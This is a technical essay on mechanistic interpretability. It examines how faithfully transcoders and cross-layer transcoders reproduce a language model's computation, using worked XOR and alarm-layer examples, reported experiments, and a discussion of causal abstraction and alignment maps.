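When the first reading is large, $\sigma$ passes it on almost unchanged, so the neuron roughly multiplies two numbers. If both readings equal $x$, the result is close to $x^2$, a smooth curve with no folds. A ReLU transcoder has to approximate this curve with straight pieces, and it can place the folds between them in different ways. Between 0 and 1, we could join the points of the curve at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which puts folds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. We could also use the tangents at the same five points, which meet at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Both approximations are off by at most 1/64, but they have no folds in common, so it would be wrong to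 read either set of thresholds as a fact about the layer.

### How much trained transcoders recover

Theory doesn't settle what transcoders learn, so we have to look at trained ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have high cosine similarity to those of one neuron. The threshold was usually 0.6 or 0.7, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They treat the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate units, because the neuron responds to different inputs in each case.

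Neuron features make up a minority of each transcoder but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of Gemma models, they account for 58% of feature activity at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. A neuron's activation on a token usually predicts very accurately whether its feature will be active. But in one closely examined layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron, so even a close copy covers only some of what the neuron does.

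The features that aren't neuron features are harder to connect to the original. The Jacobian alignment of 0.3 mentioned earlier is the cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix of derivatives and the layer's. In the same Gemma layer, the neuron features alone have about the same alignment as the whole transcoder, while the other features alone have an alignment of about 0.05.

This test doesn't simply favour single neurons. Imagine a feature that stands for four neurons working together, all active and equally important, and suppose that their reading directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and likewise their writing directions. The feature's encoder then has a dot product of 1/2 with each neuron's reading direction, and its decoder has a dot product of 1/2 with each writing direction. Its overlap with the layer's Jacobian is

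$$4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1,$$

which is exactly what a perfect copy of one neuron would contribute. The score of 0.05 is therefore evidence that most of the other features don't stand for such groups either. It isn't conclusive, because derivatives describe only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test how these features respond to larger ones.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that had a close match in the other run. These are the results for three transcoder sizes, again for that Gemma layer.

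| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that recurred across runs. In the largest transcoder, about 98% of features had no close match in the other run. If each of those features corresponded to something definite in the layer, we would expect the two runs to share more of them.

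The paper's abstract overstates the case when it says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. In the largest transcoder, slightly more than half of the recurring features are not neuron features, and what they represent is still unclear.

The starting weights strongly influence which features a transcoder learns. In one type of training, features that weren't neuron features often stayed close to the random directions they started from. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the encoder directions near those of neurons, the share of features that resembled a neuron after training (with a looser threshold of 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster, so the loss is no reason to prefer one set of features over the other.

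### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran an experiment without learned features. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, around 50 of them, and set the others to zero. This alone damaged the model badly, so they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the predictions.

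Some of what transcoders learn to reduce reconstruction error therefore seems not to affect the model's predictions, like the values in CompCert's dead registers. The comparison between neurons and transcoders isn't entirely even, because the linear map was trained partly to minimize KL divergence, which gives the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct.

Transcoders also have features that no single neuron matches. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the feature and the neuron that best recognised it. The feature's strongest activation fell on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. In another case, when Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active in one layer, and each of these neurons also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder had features specifically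 for "red", which combined two to four neurons. If those neurons represent "red" only in combination, the transcoder's features are a better description than a list of neurons.

Olah distinguishes two worries about a replacement. It may use a different mechanism from the original, or it may describe the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for example by using many separate features for something that varies continuously. The second problem makes the model harder to understand, but the description is still accurate. Two transcoders with different features could in principle both describe the right mechanism. If they did, both should respond to small changes in the input roughly as the layer does, and the low Jacobian score suggests that features other than neuron features mostly don't.

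### A language model with known parts

Neurons are an imperfect standard for judging features, since a model may represent things with combinations of neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid much of this difficulty by building a language model whose neurons are readable from the start. They trained the five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule lets only eight be active on any token. When another AI model described a neuron and then used the description to predict where the neuron would be active, it was right 87% of the time. It was right 61% of the time for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

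Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder on the middle layer. They gave it 8,192 features and let eight be active at once, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalised reconstruction error was only about 0.01. For each vector that a true neuron writes, they found the most similar vector that a transcoder feature writes. These similarities averaged 0.709. For the vectors that neurons read, the average was 0.564.

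A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from a copy. It is still well above chance, since by a rough calculation the best match among 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.23. It would also just pass the 0.7 threshold that Shabalin and Piotrowski often use for a neuron feature, though the 0.564 would not. If anything, these scores overstate how well the transcoder matches the neurons, because the best match for what a neuron reads and the best match for what it writes may belong to different features.

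A less worrying explanation for the low error and moderate similarity is that the transcoder may have copied the often active neurons well and the rarely active ones badly. The reconstruction error depends mostly on neurons that are often active, while the average similarity gives every neuron the same weight. The averages don't show whether this happened.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of active features, and also trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's output.

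| Method | Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Similarity to the vectors neurons write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| Transcoder | 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | 0.036 | 0.464 |

Transcoders with lower error tend to recover the true vectors better, but the differences in error are small. The third and fourth rows, for example, have nearly the same error but very different similarities. Having to predict the output from the input therefore pushes a transcoder towards the layer's own parts, as Olah's argument would suggest, but a low error doesn't show how closely it matches them.

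They also did the reverse and trained an ordinary MLP layer with only 1,024 neurons to imitate the original 8,192. Its error was 0.078, lower than that of Ameisen and colleagues' best 18-layer CLT, although the two figures come from very different models. The new neurons were very different from the original ones. On average, it took about 150 original neurons to account for 80% of what one new neuron responded to. One new neuron combined the roles of neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The smaller width forced the neurons to differ, but the example shows that a layer can imitate another fairly accurately with very different neurons.

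### Whether the difference matters

The commenter who cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs would not mind confusing layers A and B, since they give the same output at every temperature. Lange, the co-author who replied, gave the example of two models that multiply perfectly by different methods. They would agree on every input, even unfamiliar ones, but an explanation of how one multiplies would be wrong for the other. Lange thinks a cross-layer transcoder is meant to teach people how the original model solved a task, so perfect reconstruction isn't enough.

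Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a test of behaviour can only support conclusions about differences that show up in behaviour. They compare replacement models to model organisms, which biologists study in place of the animal they are interested in, relying on a similarity that people seldom test. Their argument concerns matching final outputs. Matching every layer is a stricter test, but the same argument applies inside each layer, because training compares only the layer's inputs and outputs.

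In practice the two sides disagree less than it seems. Nobody can check a language model on every input, so even people who care only about behaviour need a reason, such as a shared mechanism, to expect a replacement to keep agreeing with the original on untested inputs. Real transcoders don't match their layers on every input, so for now both sides have the same reason to worry that the replacement will diverge from the original.

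People disagree mainly about cases like A and B, depending on what they want to do with the explanation. Either account is good enough for predicting the alarm. But suppose an engineer wants to stop the alarm responding to heat while keeping its response to cold. Deleting the "too hot" neuron in layer A does that. Layer B has no such neuron, and if the engineer deletes the nearest equivalent, "not too hot", the output becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1$, which still rises with heat and no longer responds to cold.

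## Features that write to later layers and skip intermediate steps

A per-layer transcoder can differ from the original inside its own layer, as alarm layers A and B do, but it can pass information to the next layer only through the residual stream. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature in an early layer can also write part of a much later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Georg Lange and colleagues, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) shows that this lets a CLT skip a step that the original performs and still match the original at every layer.

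### A network with two known steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its mechanism in advance. The network takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It has no attention, only two MLP layers that add their results to a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons,

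$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1), \end{aligned}$$

and the second layer has one,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Each of the nine values has its own place in the stream. Here are three of the 16 possible inputs:

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
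| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

They then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with about two active features per input. It used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false. Together they act as a lookup table that detects the combination of inputs and writes both the first layer's output and, one layer later, the final answer.

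Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also matched it perfectly, but they kept the second step. The second transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the expression was true.

An intervention shows the difference. On the input 1, −1, 1, −1, the neurons e and g are both 1, and so is i. Suppose we set e to 0 after the first layer has run. The original's second layer then computes

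$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0.$$

The CLT still gives 1, because the features that write i have already read a, b, c and d before the change, and nothing in its second layer reads e. A circuit drawn from this CLT would have arrows to i from the inputs but none from e, although the original needs e to compute the answer.

One commenter on the blog-post version suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. The trained CLT might well fail there, but a shortcut doesn't have to. Consider the four features

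$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big),$$

one for each choice of signs. Their sum equals i on all 16 inputs, and in fact on every input between −1 and 1. If $|a-b|$ and $|c-d|$ are both at least 1, the sum and i both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b|+|c-d|-3)$, and if either is smaller, both are 0. A CLT that copied e, f, g and h and added these four features would match both layers throughout that range. It would also have the same derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d, and it would still skip the second step. The two finally disagree outside the range. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

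### Why training favours the shortcut

The reconstruction error can't separate the two mechanisms here, since both bring it to zero, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. That penalty, $\lambda\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell})$ for each feature, depends on the length of the vector that joins all the feature's decoder directions. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

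$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\dots+1^2} = \sqrt N.$$

Using a separate feature for each layer would give $N$ vectors with a total length of $N$. For nine layers, the total length would be 9, compared with 3 for a single feature that writes to all nine.

The tanh widens the gap. With $c$, $\lambda$ and the activation all equal to 1, the penalty for a feature that writes to one layer is tanh(1), or about 0.76, so nine such features have a total penalty of 6.9. The penalty for a single feature that writes to all nine layers is tanh(3), which is just under 1. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty.

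Other kinds of CLT have the same incentive. A TopK CLT limits the number of active features but does not penalize extra decoder directions. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that ranks a token's features across all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vector, so writing to more layers improves its chance of selection.

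One disadvantage of shortcuts is that they tend to need more features. To compute the AND of $k$ XORs, a network like the one above needs $2k+1$ neurons, while the shortcut with one feature for every choice of signs needs $2^k$ features. That is only 4 for two XORs, but 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. The penalty doesn't discourage using this many features, because at most one of them is active at a time. Only the total size of the CLT limits their number, and Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for the richer inputs of a real language model. If so, shortcuts are most likely where a few combinations make up much of the text, as in passages that many documents repeat word for word.

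A CLT feature writes only at its own token position, so an early feature also can't replace a later step that depends on information that attention hasn't yet brought from another token.

### Active features as additional state

The CLT replacement has to carry more than the residual stream from layer to layer, because the contributions of active first-layer features to later layers haven't been added to the stream yet. In the two-layer example, its state after the first layer is a pair $(s, p)$, where $s$ is the stream and $p$ is the pending contribution to the second layer's output.

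Equality of the two streams is therefore no longer enough for a simulation. Two replacement states can have the same $s$ but different $p$, and they will lead to different answers. For the trained CLT, which has no active features in its second layer, a working relation must also require

$$p = \mathrm{MLP}_2(s).$$

The pending contribution has to equal what the original's second layer will compute. This is true in every normal run on the 16 inputs. Setting e to 0 changes $s$ but not $p$, so the condition fails and the two models give different answers.

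Unlike a history variable, $p$ affects the result. If we delete $p$, the CLT no longer produces the answer, because no other part of the CLT computes it.

This also weakens Olah's argument that matching every layer leaves little room for a different method. In the XOR example, the CLT computes the final answer from the inputs without using the values that training compares after the first layer. Training checks that e, f, g and h are correct, but it doesn't require the CLT to use them. Where attention doesn't prevent it, a CLT could compute every layer's output directly from first-layer features. Comparing every layer would then test several answers separately instead of following one calculation through its steps.

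### Evidence from language models

No one knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues tested a prediction of their explanation instead. If extra decoder directions add little to the training penalty, a CLT should do more of its computation in early layers than per-layer transcoders do.

They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The comparison is fair because they trained the per-layer transcoders together on a summed loss, so those transcoders were just as free to use more features in some layers than in others.

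The pattern in a larger model is less lopsided. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and allowed 360 active features per token in total. When they gave each layer ten features, the middle layers were by far the hardest to reconstruct. When training could divide the 360 freely, harder layers mostly received more features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received 13.8, and the last layer received only 0.9. They attribute both exceptions to early features that write to later layers, as Lange and colleagues would predict. However, they trained only CLTs, so we can't compare against a per-layer baseline to tell how much of the pattern comes from cross-layer writing.

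Lange and colleagues also traced circuits for 60 prompts in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using publicly available transcoders. For each prompt, they took the model's top prediction and added up the circuit's positive contributions layer by layer. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew roughly linearly. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

That difference is striking but hard to interpret. The two sets of transcoders came from different groups, which may have trained them differently. The method also assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature reads. If a feature reads in layer 1 and correctly represents something that layers 1 to 10 build together, its whole contribution still counts as early.

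The paper's most detailed case is a sentence from the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies a lot of free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features appear to produce this prediction together. One promotes any form of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model applies general grammar, and a small memorised component selects the exact word.

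The CLT has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its feature that promotes "sell" gets its input mainly from features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model has simply memorised the licence.

To test the verb-list features, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. Pushing the model's internal state moderately against these features changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same push had a similar effect on its predictions in a licence the researchers invented, which the model can't have memorised.

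These tests show that the information is present in Gemma's own state and that the direction the features write affects the tense of the next word. They don't show that Gemma gets from the information to the tense through the steps in the per-layer circuit. A direction that promotes present-tense verbs would probably change the tense whatever normally activates it. Lange and colleagues concede that without a known answer they can't be certain which account is right. Gemma may look the phrase up, in which case the CLT is faithful and the per-layer transcoders include an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't take.

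Shabalin and Piotrowski approached the question through the weights of two public CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For a feature that reads at layer $\ell$, they computed the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers,

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2},$$

and compared it with how closely the feature's encoder direction resembles that of a neuron in layer $\ell$. In all eight layers they examined, the features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less. The correlations range from −0.59 to −0.93. Features unlike any neuron typically send over 80% of their squared length to later layers, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in the late layers sends about half.

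They call this work preliminary and suggest that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original's computation. The correlation is weaker evidence than its size implies, because correct features could produce it too. If neurons in several layers jointly compute something, a feature that represents the result needn't resemble any single neuron in the layer where it reads its input.

### When one feature for several layers is correct

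The reason to use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is that its features can write to later layers and skip intermediate steps. Several consecutive layers may act like one large MLP layer, each adding part of the same result without using what the others have added. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. When this happens, a single CLT feature describes the computation better than a separate feature for each layer.

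Convenience is another reason to let features skip layers. *CLT-Forge* notes that per-layer circuits can grow to hundreds of features. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the per-layer circuit for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT replaces with features in layer 1. For a prompt of this type, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Long paths are also fragile, since a single missing feature can stop a researcher from tracing the path further back.

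In the same example, the CLT's circuit omits steps that appear in the per-layer circuit. There, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT has a different causal structure from the original, and that if the original does contain this back-and-forth, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

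To distinguish correct merging from skipping, Lange and colleagues propose breaking the connection between two layers. The experimenter hides the first layer's contribution from the second layer only, then checks what the second layer writes. Removing a neuron from the first layer wouldn't distinguish the two, because the final result may change in either case.

Suppose that two layers write to the same direction. In one network, both layers read an input $x=1$ directly, and they write $0.4x$ and $0.6x$. In another, each layer adds half of the current value of $y$, which starts at 1. The first layer adds 0.5, raising $y$ to 1.5, and the second adds 0.75. A CLT could describe either network with a single first-layer feature that writes to both layers. The table compares these two networks with the XOR network on a true input.

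| Network | Second layer writes, normally | Second layer writes, first layer's contribution hidden | CLT writes, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers read $x$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Amplification | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is fully right only when the second layer doesn't use the first layer's contribution. When the second layer amplifies that contribution, the CLT labels the concept correctly and gives the right values in normal runs, but it overestimates what the second layer does after an intervention. Many of the chains that CLTs shorten involve amplification, so merging their steps may be fine for a summary but wrong for predicting the effect of an edit.

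Lange and colleagues also offer a quicker test, which compares the directions that the two layers write. They say that if the directions are nearly at right angles, the first layer must be computing something separate that the second transforms. The directions alone can't establish that, because one layer might write "capital city" and the next "Scandinavia", with both reading the token "Copenhagen" directly. Those directions could be at right angles even though the second layer uses nothing from the first. Hiding the first layer's contribution from the second would show whether the second uses it.

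The length of a feature's decoder directions also doesn't show that the feature belongs to many layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined this for crosscoders, a related type of dictionary whose features can read from many layers as well as write to them. The decoder lengths of ordinary crosscoder features are spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. Changing how weights are shared between layers and randomly hiding some layers during training roughly doubled the average score for how well a feature draws on several layers. High-scoring features tended to stand for recognisable concepts, such as US states, while low-scoring ones mostly tracked surface patterns, such as digits. *fmxcoders* supports the idea that some features span layers, but it also shows that training doesn't reliably find them.

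### Possible fixes

Improving a CLT's scores won't necessarily stop it from skipping steps. One common measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. Every step loses some influence to error terms, so shorter paths tend to score higher. If each step keeps 75%, a path of two steps keeps 56% and a path of four keeps 32%. Part of the CLT's lead over per-layer transcoders in the earlier example about examiner interviews may therefore come from skipping steps. *CLT-Forge* also found that training directly on the score was unstable and noisy.

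Lange and colleagues think the most promising experiment is to change the sparsity penalty. They would add up the lengths of the decoder vectors for each layer instead of taking the length of the joined vector, so that writing to $N$ layers counts as $N$ rather than $\sqrt N$. They hadn't trained a CLT this way. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers, and found the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

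The tanh may explain that result. In the nine-layer example, the change raises the number inside it from 3 to 9, but tanh(3) is already 0.995 and tanh can never exceed 1. Nine separate features would still cost 6.9. To remove the discount, the penalty would have to apply the tanh to each layer's decoder direction separately and then add up the results:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

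One feature that writes to nine layers would then incur the same penalty as nine features that write to one layer each. This would penalize correct merging just as heavily, so training would push the CLT much less toward merging features at all.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest jumps and greatly reduce the computing resources needed for training. An 80-layer model needs 3,240 sets of decoder directions if every layer can write to itself and all later layers, but only about 400 if each can write to five. This limit wouldn't help with the XOR network, where the skipped step is in the next layer.

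Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in L0 between layers, though this could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Another idea is to reward features whose activity tracks that of the original model's neurons, though this makes the features somewhat harder to interpret.

Olah's derivative penalty would detect the skipped step in the XOR network if training applied it to each layer's own input. On a true input, the original's second layer responds equally to e, f, g and h, so its Jacobian has four entries of 1. The trained CLT's second layer has no active features, so its Jacobian is zero and the penalty is 4. Derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d would not be enough, because they can match exactly even when a step is skipped, as they do for the four-feature shortcut.

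## Correspondence under intervention and its limits

In the XOR network, setting e to 0 exposed the CLT's shortcut. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm and a network match only if they respond alike to such interventions on their internal states, as well as when they run undisturbed.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the idea to say when a physical system carries out a given computation. The definition needs two translations. One, $\tau$, turns the network's state into a state of the algorithm, and the other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Write $\mathrm{Run}(N_i)$ for the values of all the variables in network $N$ after it runs with intervention $i$. Algorithm $A$ abstracts the network if

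$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ in an agreed set. In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

### An interchange intervention

Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of bits are alike, meaning that the bits are equal in both pairs or in neither. A two-step algorithm sets $B_1 = 1$ if the bits in the first pair are equal and $B_2 = 1$ if the bits in the second pair are equal, then answers $C = 1$ if $B_1 = B_2$.

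A small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues describe, does the same with ReLU neurons. Its first layer computes

$$p_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad p_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad q_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad q_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The remaining layers compute $y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99(p+q)\big)$, where $p = p_1+p_2$ and $q = q_1+q_2$. We translate $p_1 = p_2$ as $B_1 = 1$, $q_1 = q_2$ as $B_2 = 1$, and $y = 0$ as $C = 1$.

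An interchange intervention copies part of the state from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. Here we copy $p_1$ and $p_2$, which corresponds to copying $B_1$ in the algorithm.

| Run | $p_1, p_2$ | $q_1, q_2$ | $y$ | $B_1, B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
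| Base input with $p_1, p_2$ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The mixed run gives the answer 1 in both the network and the algorithm, though neither ordinary run does. For large networks, researchers report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after a swap.

### Matching from every possible state

For a per-layer transcoder, the translation at each layer boundary is the identity. Suppose each replacement layer $g_\ell$ gives the same result as the original layer $f_\ell$ from every possible state, including states that no text produces. If a researcher sets the state entering layer $k$ to some vector $c$ in both models, both enter the next layer in the same state, because $g_k(c) = f_k(c)$. By the induction from the compiler proofs, their states also match at every later layer. Every intervention at a layer boundary therefore has the same effect on both models.

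Conversely, if setting the state to $c$ leads to the same next state in both models for every $c$, then the two layers compute the same function.

Matching only from reachable states guarantees much less. Replacing the whole state with the state from another run tests nothing new, because the base run then continues as the source run would have. Replacing only part of the state can create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, when we set e to 0 in the XOR network, the stream still contained $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, which normally make e equal to 1.

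A model that skips steps fails the stronger condition because its later outputs don't depend on the intermediate values in the way the original's do. But the condition doesn't cover the parts inside a layer. For example, alarm layers A and B give the same outputs under every intervention on the temperature, though deleting a neuron inside them can make their outputs differ.

### Perturbing features in the original model

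Researchers can't test every state of a language model, so they choose a few interventions. Ameisen and colleagues take a feature from a circuit, change its activation (often to the negative of its usual value), and add the resulting change in the feature's output to the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they apply the change over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range otherwise fixed, and let the later layers respond. They then check whether other features and the model's output change as the circuit predicts.

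One circuit from Ameisen and colleagues describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. Adding 9 to itself would give a last digit of 8, but they warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2.

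These tests freeze attention weights at their original values, so they miss any effect that a change would have had on attention. In a case study on acronyms, Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group of features, the range of layers that most suppressed the model's answer, which makes finding an effect more likely.

They also tested pairs of features more systematically, comparing the influence that the circuit assigns to the earlier feature with how much the later one actually changed when they removed the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the circuit put all the effects in the right order. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right.

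A broader test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compares everything that follows. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of

$$2(1-0.8) = 0.4$$

times their squared length. So after one layer the responses are probably about the right size but point in somewhat different directions, roughly 37 degrees apart.

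Over later layers, the directions gradually drift further apart, while the sizes can become very inaccurate. Larger CLTs score better on the training objective, with lower reconstruction error, but respond less faithfully to interventions, doing worse on size and slightly worse on direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the wrong sizes come from freezing the numbers the model divides its vectors by, since the original can rescale a large disturbance and the local model can't. That may well be part of the reason, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger CLTs do worse.

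### Unrestricted maps match anything

In the pairs network, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. Trained networks rarely have this structure, so researchers first re-express a layer's state $h$ in new coordinates, $\phi(h)$, using a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the new coordinates between two runs and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to rotations or other linear maps.

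Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs lead to the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
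- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable, and prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second.

The proof constructs $\phi$ so that each state has a different number in every coordinate. This is possible because inputs can produce only a countable number of states, and there are far more real numbers than that. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far. If a researcher swaps the coordinate that stands for $B_1$, the resulting vector has the source's number in that coordinate and the base's numbers everywhere else. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be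 defined to send it to a state from which the network outputs whatever the algorithm would answer. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, the match provides no evidence about how the network does the task.

Trained maps came surprisingly close to this. On a version of the pairs task, rotations matched the two-step algorithm much less well in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, while flexible non-linear maps matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. The difference between layers looks like evidence about where the network stores the variables, but it depends on the kind of map used. Even a network with random weights matched the algorithm on over 80% of swaps.

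Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, even though such models can't do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the largest of these maps gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

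These random models break the fifth condition, so the experiments go further than the theorem in this respect, but they fall short of it in another. One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first input before computing the answer, never matched on much more than half of the swaps with any of the maps tried. The paper attributes this to the maps being too small. In the experiment with names, the trained maps failed on names absent from their training data.

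### The case for restricted maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They hold that a network implements any algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map makes it possible, in principle, to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they also hold that not every such algorithm explains what the network does.

They illustrate the difference with a circuit that solves the pairs task while skipping a step, much as a CLT can. The variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it, so changing its value has no effect. Another variable, $D_2$, determines the answer from all four inputs. A suitable map still aligns this circuit with the two-step algorithm, but the interventions become strange. To carry out "set $B_1$ to 1", we have to set $D_1$ to 1 and also rewire $D_2$ so that it checks only the second pair.

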